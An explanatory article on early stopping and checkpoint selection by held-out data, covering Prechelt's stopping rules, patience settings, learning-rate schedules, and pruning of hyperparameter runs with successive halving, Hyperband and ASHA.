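# Choosing when to stop training or fine-tuning by held-out data

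## What does it mean to stop training by held-out data?

Early stopping is a method for deciding how long to train a machine-learning model. Before training begins, developers set aside some examples, called held-out data. They check the model's performance on these examples from time to time during training, and once it stops improving, they end the run or go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. Developers use the method both for small networks that sort images and for large language models, where they may measure performance by how often the model gives a harmful answer.

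### Training, step by step

A neural network uses a large collection of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights so that the outputs come closer to the ones the developers want. A loss function measures the remaining difference, so a lower loss means a better fit.

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes training as a cycle of two passes, repeated many times. In the forward pass, the network processes a small group of examples, called a batch, and the program adds up the loss on them. In the backward pass, the program works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that loss, then moves the weight slightly in that direction. A weight w becomes w − α · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with w, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the move.

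One such cycle is a step. An epoch is one full pass through the training set, so with 1,000 examples in batches of 50, an epoch takes 20 steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, and each one is a complete, usable model. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and another at the end of a 756-step run, which gave them 31 candidate models.

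### Why the training loss cannot say when to stop

Each step aims to lower the loss on the training set. What developers want is a low loss on examples that the model has never met, and the two quantities have different definitions. For a model f, a loss ℓ and n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ):

training error = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

generalization error = the expected value of ℓ(f(x), y) over new examples (x, y) from the same source

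Nobody can compute a model's expected loss on new examples exactly, since that would take an endless supply of them, but a sample not used in training can provide an estimate. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains why the sample must be fresh. If the model is already fixed when it is evaluated on the sample, its average loss there is an ordinary sample mean, which is correct on average. The loss on the training examples is not such an estimate, because the training process chose the weights to make that loss small.

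A model overfits when it fits peculiarities of its training data and performs worse on new data as a result. *Lecture 5* (2020), a set of University of Toronto course notes, gives an example. Suppose that in a collection of handwritten digits, every picture of a 9 happens to have pixel 122 switched on, and every other picture has it off. A model could classify all the training 9s correctly from that pixel alone. Its training loss would be very low, but it would fail on the next 9 written by someone else.

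An experiment in Deep Learning with Python's *Fundamentals of ML* shuffles the labels in a standard set of handwritten digits, so that they no longer have any relation to the pictures, and trains a small network on them. The training loss still falls because the network memorises which label belongs to which picture, so anyone who looked only at that loss would conclude that the run was going well. Accuracy on held-out pictures stays at about 10%, which is what guessing among ten digits would give.

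With ordinary labels, training and held-out loss usually fall together at first; then the held-out loss levels off and begins to rise while the training loss keeps falling. In the same chapter, a network with two layers of 128 units reaches that turn after eight epochs. The pattern doesn't seem to be universal, though *Deep Learning with Python* calls it that. In the book's own example of a very small model, the held-out loss settles at 0.26 and stays there. *Dive into Deep Learning*'s "Generalization in Deep Learning" adds that more epochs sometimes reduce the generalization error even of a network that already fits its training data perfectly. Developers therefore have to measure whether a particular run has a turning point, and where.

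### Three sets of data and what each may decide

The standard arrangement divides the available examples into three parts, and what separates them is the kind of decision each may inform.

Developers use the training set to fit the model's weights. They use the validation set to choose the network size, the learning rate, when to stop training and which checkpoint to keep. Making these choices by performance on the training set would favour whichever option memorises best. After settling everything else, developers use the test set once to estimate how the finished model will perform.

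Stopping when the test error is lowest would therefore be what the University of Toronto notes call "cheating". If a developer picks a checkpoint because it did well on certain examples, its score on those examples is no longer an unbiased estimate of how it will do on new ones. Scores on training examples are biased for the same reason, though usually more so. The validation score has this bias by design, because developers use it to pick the checkpoint, so they reserve the test set for one unbiased measurement.

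In practice, researchers seldom discard a test set after one use, and some of the literature swaps the names "validation" and "test". Unusually, Dive into Deep Learning acknowledges that, unless it states otherwise, its experiments have no true test sets and the accuracies it reports are validation accuracies.

### The basic recipe

Prechelt, in *Early Stopping*, a practical guide that rests on 1,296 training runs, sets out the textbook form of the method in four steps:

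1. Split the data into a training set and a validation set, for example in the proportion two to one.
2. Train on the training set only, and measure the error on the validation set at intervals, for example after every fifth epoch.
3. Stop as soon as the validation error is higher than at the previous check.
4. Return the weights from that previous check.

Suppose the validation loss is 0.90 after five epochs, 0.70 after ten, 0.62 after fifteen and 0.66 after twenty. Training stops at epoch 20 and returns the checkpoint from epoch 15. The training loss does not affect the decision, though it was very likely still falling.

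The third step is too hasty for practical use, because validation error fluctuates from check to check and a single rise may mean nothing. Practitioners therefore prefer more tolerant rules. The most common rules set a patience, which is the number of checks without improvement allowed before the run ends. The fourth step then also needs a small change, because the last check before the stop is no longer the best one. In his experiments, Prechelt returned the weights with the lowest validation error from the whole run. The program needs to keep only one spare copy of the weights, which it overwrites whenever validation error reaches a new low.

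The first step has a larger drawback, which is that the model does not learn from the examples in the validation set. Prechelt used half of each dataset for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing, on problems with as few as 214 examples. For a real application, he suggests putting the validation examples back once a reasonable stopping time is known, then training again from scratch on the larger set. The developer then has no validation set to monitor during the second run, and has to trust that a stopping time found on less data still works.

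### Ending a run and choosing a checkpoint

The recipe combines two decisions that developers can also make separately. One is to end the run, which saves computation. The other is to choose which checkpoint to keep, which may yield a better model but saves no computation if the run is already over.

Dive into Deep Learning mentions models that train for days on eight or more graphics processors, where a well-tuned stopping rule can save days of researchers' time and thousands of dollars. However, the developer doesn't learn how the rest of the run would have gone. If a rule had ended one of the 756-step runs of Chang and colleagues at step 300, it would have saved about 60% of the steps, but nobody would have learned whether a checkpoint at step 500 was better.

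A developer can instead finish the run and choose a checkpoint afterwards. This requires training to the end, storing the checkpoints and scoring each one, but it lets the developer compare them all. Chang and colleagues studied this choice on its own, using 75 completed runs with 1,038 checkpoints in total. In the median run, the best checkpoint was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the worst. That gap makes the choice look worthwhile, but a validation set of limited size may not identify the best checkpoint. They therefore compared every method of choosing with the simplest alternative, keeping the last checkpoint, which needs no validation data.

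Software often combines stopping a run with choosing a checkpoint. The early-stopping function in Keras, a widely used programming library, ends the run when the validation score stops improving and stores the best state of the model up to then. The distinction still matters when interpreting evidence, because a result about choosing among finished checkpoints does not show that a rule would have stopped at the right time without using scores from later checkpoints.

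### What "performance" means when the model is already trained

So far the measure has been the loss or the share of correct labels. Much current work starts from a language model already trained on a very large body of text, and there researchers also have to choose what to measure.

Fine-tuning is further training of such a model on a smaller, chosen set of data, usually to adapt it to a new field. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, warn that even a small, narrow fine-tune can cause harmful behaviour far outside that field, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Held-out performance can therefore mean either skill at the new task or the rate of harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports both for models fine-tuned to write insecure code, with separate coding and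 alignment scores for checkpoints saved every five steps of a 40-step run. A developer who tracked only the coding score could miss a decline in alignment while the coding score improved.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) defines supervised fine-tuning as tuning a model's weights to make example answers, which come from people or from a stronger model, as likely as possible. The natural held-out measure is the loss on example answers kept out of training, averaged over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of each answer. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39. The alternative is to let the model write its own answers to held-out questions and count how many are correct. The loss is computed for each token as if everything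 before it matched the example, while accuracy is measured on whole answers that the model produced alone, and the best checkpoint by one measure may not be the best by the other.

Training on a learned reward uses scores instead of example answers. People judge some answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that score highly. Such training is notoriously unstable, according to *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), and developers usually choose a checkpoint by its training or validation performance or by trying out every one they saved. Held-out performance here can be the average reward on prompts kept out of training. But the reward model gives only a proxy reward, an imperfect score, and testing on new prompts does not correct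 its errors. For a more accurate measure, a developer needs a gold reward, a score that better represents what people want, such as fresh human judgements.

Safety fine-tuning is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave as intended. Developers can measure this by the share of held-out harmful requests that still get a harmful answer. Because a model that refuses everything would do well on that measure, they also need to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. If no checkpoint is best on both measures, developers have to decide how many needless refusals to accept in exchange for fewer harmful answers.

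### The assumption behind every stopping rule

Whatever the measure, a stopping rule works only if the held-out data resemble future use and have not shaped the model.

Prechelt states that the method assumes the error on the validation set will be similar to the error in real use. The usual mathematical form of this assumption is that all examples, past and future, come independently from the same distribution. This assumption is easy to violate by accident. *Deep Learning with Python* describes a dataset of digits sorted by class, where a developer who trains on the first 80% gets a model that has seen only the digits 0 to 7 and then tests it only on 8s and 9s. Shuffling before the split fixes this problem, but if the task is to predict the future from the past, shuffling lets the model train on data from the future. In that case, the held-out examples must all come later than the training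 examples.

A validation set always shapes the model a little, because developers use its results to choose when to stop training. The assumption that held-out data doesn't shape the model is weakest in three circumstances. The set may be small, so that chance affects its scores. Developers may have reused it, so that earlier results guided what they tried next. Or it may have been seen already, either because copies of it are in the training data or because the developer knew its contents while building the model.

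## Which rules decide when to stop a single run?

Real validation curves are jagged. In Prechelt's example, the validation error of a small network with two hidden layers passes through 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400. The lowest is at epoch 205. Four of the 16, including that one, were the lowest point so far when they occurred, so someone watching the run could have wrongly concluded three times before then that the error had reached its minimum.

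Waiting may not be worthwhile, however. In that run, training to epoch 400 takes about seven times as long as stopping just after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, and lowers the validation error by 1.1%.

Validation curves are jagged partly because training moves in steps of finite size, some of which make the model worse until later steps correct them, and partly because scores on a finite validation set are noisy. Prechelt found no typical shape, as some curves never improve on their first minimum while others improve even on their third. Any stopping rule is therefore a guess about how severe or how long a bad stretch can be before recovery becomes unlikely.

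### Prechelt's three families

Write E_tr(t) and E_va(t) for the average error per example on the training set and the validation set after epoch t, and E_opt(t) for the lowest validation error up to that epoch. Prechelt's first family uses the generalization loss, which is the percentage by which the current validation error exceeds the lowest so far:

GL(t) = 100 · (E_va(t) / E_opt(t) − 1)

The rule stops training after the first epoch at which GL(t) exceeds a chosen threshold, which is 2% for GL2 and 5% for GL5.

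A rise in validation error may matter less while the network is still learning fast, because later training has a better chance of undoing it. The second family, PQ, allows for this by dividing the generalization loss by a measure of training progress. Prechelt cuts the run into strips of k epochs (he uses k = 5) and compares the average training error in a strip with the lowest training error in the same strip:

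P_k(t) = 1000 · (average of E_tr over the strip / minimum of E_tr over the strip − 1)

The rule stops training at the end of the first strip in which GL(t) / P_k(t) exceeds the threshold. Suppose the generalization loss is 3%. If the training error fell from 0.30 to 0.26 in even steps during the strip, progress is about 77 and the quotient is 0.04. If the training error hardly changed, with values of 0.202, 0.201, 0.200, 0.200 and 0.200, progress is 3 and the quotient is 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the first run continues and the second stops.

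The third family, UP, has a parameter s and stops training when the validation error at the end of a strip has risen s times in a row, regardless of the size of the increases. Because each error is compared only with the one from the strip before, the rule still works if the error stays above an old minimum for a long time, as it may when a developer removes connections from the network during training.

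None of these rules is certain to end a run, so Prechelt also stops training when progress falls below 0.1 or after 3,000 epochs.

### Patience and minimum improvement

Present software mostly relies on the simpler rule of patience. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, define it formally. With patience T, training stops after the first epoch t > T for which none of the last T epochs has beaten epoch t − T:

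E_va(t − T) ≤ E_va(j) for every j from t − T + 1 to t

A tie does not count as an improvement. If T equals the planned number of epochs, the rule never ends a run early, leaving only the choice among finished checkpoints.

Patience resembles UP, but it compares each validation result with the best so far, whereas UP compares it with the previous one. If validation error jumps and then falls slowly without reaching its old minimum, patience eventually stops the run, however long the patience is set, while UP lets it continue. A flat curve also triggers patience but never UP.

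Developers usually combine patience with a minimum improvement, so that tiny gains do not prolong a run. In Keras' stopping function, documented in *EarlyStopping*, `min_delta` sets this minimum, and any smaller absolute change counts as no improvement. Another setting delays monitoring for a number of epochs at the start, when a model may not improve at all.

The default patience is 0 in Keras and 1 in older documentation for Hugging Face's language-model library. With either setting, a single check without improvement ends the run, which is close to the basic recipe's hasty rule of stopping at the first rise. Keras also keeps the weights from the last step by default, and returns the best ones only if the developer sets `restore_best_weights`.

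To see how the rules differ, suppose eight epochs give validation errors of 0.50, 0.42, 0.38, 0.39, 0.37, 0.38, 0.40 and 0.41, and every rule returns the checkpoint with the lowest error so far when it stops training.

| Rule | Stops after epoch | Error of the returned checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First rise | 4 | 0.38 |
| GL, threshold 2 | 4 | 0.38 |
| GL, threshold 5 | 7 | 0.37 |
| Patience 2 | 7 | 0.37 |
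| UP, two successive rises, checked every epoch | 7 | 0.37 |
| UP, three successive rises, checked every epoch | 8 | 0.37 |

At epoch 4 the error is 2.6% above its minimum, so GL2 stops the run but GL5 does not. GL5 stops it at epoch 7, when the error is 8.1% above the new minimum. Patience 2 continues past epoch 4 because the error improves at epoch 5, then stops at epoch 7 after two epochs without improvement. With a minimum improvement of 0.02, the fall from 0.38 to 0.37 does not count, and patience 2 stops at epoch 5. The more tolerant rules reach an error 0.01 lower here but train for three or four more epochs.

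### What slower rules bought in Prechelt's experiment

Prechelt measured this trade-off between training time and accuracy on 12 problems, nine classification and three approximation. He split each dataset three ways, at random except for one chronological split, and trained 12 network layouts three times on each split, for a total of 1,296 runs. He applied the same 14 stopping rules to every run, so differences between rules do not come from differences between runs.

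The table gives some of his averages. Training time and test error are relative to GL2. The last column gives the share of runs in which a rule reached the lowest validation error of any of the 14 rules.

| Rule | Training time | Test error | Found the run's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP, 2 rises | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| GL2 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| UP, 4 rises | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| GL5 | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
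| UP, 6 rises | 2.38 | 0.990 | 74% |
| PQ, threshold 3 | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |

On average, the slowest rule in this table gives about 4% lower test error than the fastest and takes about four times as long to train, which is the result people usually cite from the experiment. Most of that reduction comes from switching from the fastest rule to GL2, which removes 2.3% of the error and takes 30% more time. Switching from GL2 to the slowest rule removes another 1.2% but triples the training time.

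Much of the extra training time is wasted in hindsight, because it comes after the checkpoint that the rule returns. Even with the fastest rules, about a fifth of the training came after that checkpoint. With PQ at threshold 3, training lasted on average about three times as long as it took to reach the returned checkpoint, and one run in five still missed the best result.

Prechelt advises using a fast rule unless an improvement of around 4% is worth training four times as long. For a developer who plans several runs and will keep the best, he recommends GL, which has the highest chance of finding a good result for its speed. For the best average quality from single runs, he recommends PQ if the network overfits very little and UP otherwise. The journal version of the study, *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation* (Prechelt, 1998), describes any systematic differences between the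 families as insignificant, so how long a rule waits seems to matter more than which formula it uses. The exception was a problem about buildings, which had the chronological split as one of its three. Every GL rule did badly on that problem, while the slower UP and PQ rules did well.

It is unclear how widely Prechelt's results apply. Every run used the same training algorithm, which updated the weights once per epoch, and the datasets held at most 7,200 examples. Prechelt left open whether the results apply to other algorithms, error functions and problem domains.

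A more recent test by Apicella and colleagues makes a cleaner comparison, because they trained every network for its full planned length and then worked out where a patience of 20 epochs would have stopped it. They measured how far the chosen checkpoint's test score fell below the best test score in the full run. On 26 tabular datasets, with networks of one hidden layer, choosing the checkpoint by validation accuracy from the full run kept this shortfall below 10.4% in 95% of cases. When validation accuracy also decided when to stop, the figure rose to 19.8%. The runs could last 20,000 epochs, so a patience of 20 was very short, and the study tried no other value.

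On images, the effect depended on the training loss. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, stopping made little or no difference. With a loss meant to be more robust to wrong labels, one configuration's shortfall rose from 3.7% to 97.2%. This suggests that the rule ended some runs before the network had learned much. Delaying the start of monitoring is meant to prevent this kind of failure. The study includes no language models.

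### How often to check a large model

Prechelt's networks were small enough that checking the validation error took almost no compute. With a large language model, each check means running the model on every validation example, and the compute required grows with the size of the model and the validation set.

In *GradES*, Wen, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, with and without early stopping, checking the validation loss at every 5% of the run. When they updated all the weights, early stopping cut the computation used for training by up to 25%, but the runs took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. A 14-billion-weight model took 22,466 seconds instead of 16,202. Accuracy changed by at most 0.13 percentage points for four of the five models and fell by 1.26 points for the fifth.

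The slowdown was worse with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Runs took three to seven times as long with the rule as without it. The training computation was the same either way, so the rule probably never ended a run early. If so, the 20 rounds of checks only gave developers a choice of checkpoints. Wen and colleagues were promoting a rival method that needs no validation data, and a smaller validation set would have made their baseline look better. Still, their measurements show that early stopping doesn't always save time.

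A rough estimate of how much validation checks lengthen a run helps in choosing the interval between them. If the backward pass takes twice as long as the forward pass, training on one example takes as long as scoring three. A check on 2,000 validation examples then takes about as long as 21 training steps with batches of 32. Checking every 100 steps therefore lengthens the run by about 21%, and checking every 500 steps by about 4%. Wen and colleagues report that practitioners typically check only every few thousand steps.

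A longer interval also has a drawback, because the best moment to stop may fall between two checks. The interval also affects how long a run continues without improvement before it stops. Hugging Face's current *Callbacks* documentation counts patience in evaluations, which the developer can schedule by steps or by epochs. A patience of 3 therefore means 300 steps without improvement if checks come every 100 steps, and 1,500 if they come every 500. A patience value copied from someone else's settings is of little use without the interval they used.

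When fine-tuning lasts only one to three epochs, checking after each epoch is almost useless. In a three-epoch run, the first check only sets a baseline, so a patience of 2 could stop the run no earlier than the end of the third epoch, when it ends anyway. Only a patience of 1 could shorten it. A one-epoch run is already over at its first check. The developer has to check every set number of steps instead. Chang and colleagues checked every 25 steps, so a patience of 3 covers 75 steps, or about a tenth of their 756-step run.

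The program must also save checkpoints at the right times. If it evaluates every 100 steps but saves every 500, the best score may belong to weights that were never saved. Older Hugging Face documentation also warns that training may stop late if the two intervals differ.

### Smoothing the scores or the weights

Averaging the last few scores can keep a jagged curve from triggering a rule. In the eight-epoch example, the three-epoch average is 0.433 at epoch 3, then 0.397, 0.380, 0.380, 0.383 and 0.397. The bump at epoch 4 disappears, so a first-rise rule applied to the averages stops at epoch 7 instead of epoch 4. Averaging works much like patience and has the same drawback of stopping later.

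Developers can also average the weights, which changes the model they get, unlike averaging the scores, which changes only the decision about when to stop. In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) kept a running average of a language model's weights in which the influence of old weights halves over a period equal to about 4% of the training so far. They evaluated the averaged model instead of the latest one. Their reason for averaging the weights was related to the learning rate.

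### When the learning rate assumes a fixed length

Prechelt's rules take for granted that a run can end at any epoch and leave a finished model. Most large language models train on a schedule that breaks this assumption, because it lowers the learning rate along a path that depends on the planned length. The standard one is cosine decay. Leaving out the short warm-up at the start, and with a final rate of zero, it is:

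α(t) = ½ · α_max · (1 + cos(πt / T))

Here α_max is the highest learning rate and T is the planned number of steps. The rate falls to 50% of its maximum halfway through the run and to 2.4% at the 90% mark. Since T appears in the formula, the planned end affects every step, as *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run is therefore not the same as a finished short run.

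Researchers often picture the loss surface as a river valley with steep walls. At a high learning rate, the weights move along the valley but keep bouncing between the walls. Lowering the rate lets them settle towards the floor, and the loss drops. A run that stops halfway through a cosine schedule ends before the weights can settle. Meterez and colleagues tuned separate cosine runs of various lengths on a 150-million-weight model, and found that intermediate checkpoints from a long run were substantially worse than runs planned for those lengths.

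A patience rule can make the opposite error, stopping too early, with a newer schedule called warmup-stable-decay, which holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only near the end. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (Dremov, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a model with 210 million weights trained on this schedule. The model's validation perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, stayed relatively high during the constant phase and dropped sharply in the last 20% of the run, once the rate began to fall. The paper did not test stopping rules, but if the curve flattens during the constant phase, a patience rule may end the run just before its largest improvement.

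The drop is small compared with Prechelt's thresholds. In *IMU-1* (2026), a report on training a small language model, the training loss was 3.188 without the final decay and 3.125 with a decay over the last 20% of the run, the same as with a cosine schedule. That is a difference of 2%, so GL2 would not stop a run until the loss had risen by about as much as the decay lowers it. The figures are not very firm, since a decay over the last 10% gave 3.234, worse than no decay. But they suggest that a threshold for language-model loss needs to be much tighter than one for Prechelt's networks.

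Developers can work around this problem in several ways. For a short fine-tuning run, the simplest is to let the schedule finish and then choose a checkpoint, though earlier checkpoints are at a disadvantage because their learning rate was still high. If an early checkpoint still scores best, the developer can train again with a schedule of that shorter length, which takes more compute but lets the learning rate decay properly.

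With a warmup-stable-decay learning-rate schedule, a developer can use the validation score to decide when to begin the decay instead of when to stop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this schedule as the emerging standard for training language models from scratch, usually with the decay in the last 10–20% of steps, and notes that a developer can save a checkpoint anywhere in the constant phase and continue from it. A developer who is unsure how long to train can start a separate decay from each of several such checkpoints and compare the finished models. Each trial takes extra computation, and its decay steps do not count towards the main run if training then continues from the constant phase.

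Meterez and colleagues tried to avoid having to choose a run's length in advance. They used a learning rate that was either constant or fell roughly as 1/√t, and averaged the weights to reduce the noise that decay normally reduces. They picked the settings at an early point in training and kept them fixed. On the 150-million-weight model, one continuous run then stayed within about 0.005 of the loss of separately tuned cosine runs, up to a length eight times that of the early point. On a model twice as large, it did slightly better than cosine at every later length they tested. A stopping rule could end such a run at almost any moment and still return a nearly finished model. But these models trained from scratch on data that never repeated, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work as well in fine-tuning, where data are scarce and overfitting is the reason to stop.

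## How are unpromising runs cut off before they finish?

Before training a model, developers have to choose its hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate and batch size that are not learned during training. They usually try many combinations and keep the best result. Patience is of limited help here, because a run can keep improving and still have no chance of being the best. Whether a run is worth continuing depends on how it compares with the others.

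Researchers call it pruning when they end an unpromising run early. The same word often means removing weights from a trained network to make it smaller, which is a separate technique.

An older use of the word "pruning", for decision trees, is closer to early stopping. A decision tree classifies an example by applying a series of tests, and a tree grown until it fits all its training data usually overfits. Reduced-error pruning grows the full tree first, then works up from the bottom and replaces a branch with a single answer wherever this does not raise the error on a validation set. The validation set determines how much of the tree to keep, much as it determines which checkpoint to keep in early stopping. *An Analysis of Reduced Error Pruning* (Elomaa and Kääriäinen, 2011) points out that some branches are removed only because, by chance, no validation examples reach them.

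### Comparing a run with the median

The simplest rule for pruning runs compares each one with the median of earlier runs. Golovin, Solnik and colleagues (2017), in *Google Vizier*, describe the version in Google's internal tuning service. For a score where higher is better, with oᵢ as the score at check i, the rule stops a run at check s if:

max(o₁, …, o_s) < median, over all completed runs, of their average score up to check s

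Suppose that, at their first three checks, one completed run had accuracies of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, a second had 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, and a third had 0.60, 0.70 and 0.74. Their averages are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.68, so the median is 0.60. A new run stops if its best accuracy after three checks is 0.58 but continues if it is 0.61, even though the second run had reached 0.70 by then. The rule is lenient because it compares the new run's best score with averages that include the other runs' weak early scores.

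Golovin and colleagues tried the rule on several tuning problems, including an image classifier with 16 hyperparameters and a language model with 12. With the rule, the search was two to three times as fast as random search, which tries random settings and finishes every run, and it always found the best run. They also replayed a large set of completed runs in random orders, and the rule almost never stopped the run that would have ended up best.

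The first few comparisons are the least reliable because there are few other runs to compare with. The *median_stopping_rule module* in Syne Tune, an open-source tuning library, therefore lets users set a minimum training time and a minimum number of other runs (five by default).

### Successive halving

Successive halving cuts runs much faster than the median rule. It works in rounds:

1. Start many runs with randomly chosen hyperparameters and train each for a short time.
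2. Rank them by validation loss and keep the best half.
3. Continue the survivors until each has had twice as much training as before.
4. Repeat the ranking and the cut until one run is left.

With 16 runs and a first cut after 100 steps, the computation adds up as follows:

| Runs | Trained up to step | Additional steps in this round |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100 | 1,600 |
| 8 | 200 | 800 |
| 4 | 400 | 800 |
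| 2 | 800 | 800 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 800 |

The total is 4,800 steps, compared with 25,600 for finishing all 16 runs. A developer could have finished only three runs in that many steps. The total assumes that each round continues from checkpoints, because starting each round from scratch would take 8,000 steps.

More generally, the method keeps the best 1/η of the runs and multiplies the training per run by η, where η is usually 2, 3 or 4.

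### When learning curves cross

Successive halving can discard the run that would have ended up best, because it relies on early rankings and learning curves often cross. Suppose a run with a high learning rate has a validation loss of 1.40 after 100 steps, 1.20 after 400 and 1.15 after 1,600, while a run with a low learning rate has losses of 1.90, 1.30 and 1.00. Small steps slow the low-rate run at first but later let its weights settle at a lower loss. If eight of the 16 runs have a loss below 1.90 at step 100, the first cut removes the low-rate run.

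Runs with high learning rates can also be at risk. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) gives an example in which a high learning rate that later decays ends up ahead of a low constant one. The loss before the decay gives little indication of which rate will do better after it. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) found that at high peak learning rates, a longer warmup (the period at the start when the learning rate rises gradually) can also make a run worse at first and better later.

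The harm from cutting runs off early depends on how often their learning curves cross, which *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) describes as unclear in general. The paper studied the question on four regression tasks and a set of classification tasks, and its title suggests that very early cuts worked well there. That is reassuring for ordinary tuning, but a developer could still discard the best setting if it improves slowly at first.

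An alternative is to predict where each curve will end instead of comparing current scores. Google's service also offered a rule that ends a run if it is predicted to be unlikely to beat the best result so far. Golovin and colleagues report that, on deep networks, this rule achieved results comparable to finishing every run in about half the computing time. But the prediction can be wrong if the curve later changes direction.

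### What Hyperband does about it

Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) work out in *Hyperband* when two unfinished runs can be safely compared. If the runs would end with losses ν₁ < ν₂, their order can no longer change once each run's loss is certain to stay within (ν₂ − ν₁)/2 of its final value. For final losses of 1.00 and 1.04, that margin is 0.02. Runs with closer final losses therefore need more training before one can be cut, but nobody knows the final losses in advance.

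A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between starting many runs and cutting them early, or starting a few and training them for longer. Hyperband tries several points along this range. It repeats successive halving in a series of brackets, each with fewer runs and a later first cut than the one before. Li and colleagues give an example with at most 81 epochs per run and η = 3:

| Bracket | Runs started | First cut after | Runs trained for 81 epochs |
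|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 epoch | 1 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 epochs | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 epochs | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 27 epochs | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | no cut | 5 |

Hyperband finishes every run in its last bracket, so it does not cut off slow starters there. But each bracket draws new settings at random, and Hyperband does not bring back a setting that an earlier bracket discarded. So it protects a good slow starter only if it draws that setting for one of the few runs in the later brackets.

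This protection takes a lot of extra computation. If each round starts from scratch, the five brackets use 1,701 epochs, compared with 405 for the first bracket alone. In general, Hyperband with *n* brackets takes roughly *n* times the computation of one bracket.

Whether running several brackets is worthwhile depends on the problem. On a small network for handwritten digits, Li and colleagues found that the second bracket worked best and that Hyperband did nearly as well, though nobody had to choose that bracket in advance. On three other image datasets, Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search, but repeating only the most aggressive bracket did much better on two of the three. If early rankings are reliable, most of the computation spent on brackets that cut runs later is wasted.

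### Cutting runs without waiting for the others

Successive halving has a practical drawback when many machines train runs at the same time. No run can move to the next round until every run in the current one has finished, so a single slow run can keep the other machines idle. ASHA, the asynchronous successive halving algorithm, removes this wait. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018), in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning*, describe what happens whenever a machine becomes free:

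1. Starting from the most advanced round, look for a run that is in the best 1/η of the results so far in its round and has not yet moved on.
2. If there is one, train it up to the limit of the next round.
3. If there is none, start a new run with random hyperparameters.

In the 16-run example, the better of the first two runs to reach step 100 would continue at once, even if it later ranked only tenth. Li and colleagues expect roughly √n such mistakes among n runs in the first round, or about 10 in 100 runs (10%) and 100 in 10,000 (1%). These mistakes waste some computation but do not remove good runs, because a run that has not yet moved on can still do so later.

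With 25 machines, ASHA tried more than 1,000 settings for an image classifier in just over 40 minutes. On a second problem, it reached a test error of 23% in under 25 minutes, compared with about 700 minutes on one machine. Full training runs on that problem took 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 27 minutes, so waiting for slow runs would have been especially wasteful.

ASHA does not solve the problem of crossing curves. Li and colleagues' default settings keep only a quarter of the runs at each cut and make the first cut after as little as 1/256 of the maximum training. By default, their asynchronous version of Hyperband also leaves out two brackets, the one that cuts latest and the one that never cuts. They gave up most of the protection for runs that start slowly in order to gain speed, because aggressive cuts had worked well in their experiments.

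### Many seeds for one BERT model

In an early test on language models, described in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a model with 340 million weights, 2,100 times on four language tasks. They kept the hyperparameters fixed and varied only the random seeds, which set the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the training data. They ran 625 seed combinations on each of three small datasets and 225 on a larger one, for three epochs each.

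Some runs on the small datasets failed completely and did little better than always giving the most common answer. These failures were often visible within the first epoch, so Dodge and colleagues tested a rule with one cut. It starts t runs, trains them for a fraction f of the full length and finishes only the best p. If a full run takes s steps, the total is:

(t · f + p · (1 − f)) · s

With enough computation for 20 full runs on a paraphrase-detection task, the best plan was to start 41 runs and stop all but 11 of them after 30% of training (41 × 0.3 + 11 × 0.7 = 20). Across the tasks, the best plans usually finished about half as many runs as the budget would have allowed without cuts. On three of the four tasks, the best time to cut was after 20–30% of training. On the largest dataset, early scores were less informative, and the ranking of runs came close to the final one only after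 two epochs.

Dodge and colleagues call the gains over finishing every run "small but reasonably consistent". The true gains may be slightly smaller, because they chose the best plan for each budget in hindsight, from simulations on the same runs. Choosing runs by validation score also favours lucky ones. On one task, the best of the 625 runs scored 77.3%, against 70.4% in earlier work, but the validation set had only 277 examples, so the difference is about 19 answers. Part of it is probably selection bias.

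### Fine-tuning runs of current language models

Hyperparameters still matter a great deal in fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices. In *ALTO*, Zuo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried many combinations of learning rate, batch size and matrix size on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. On school mathematics problems, the best settings gave accuracies of 73.9% on one model and 42.8% on the other, while the median settings gave 31% and 4%. Because so many settings do poorly, cutting runs early is easier here than it was with Dodge and colleagues' seeds.

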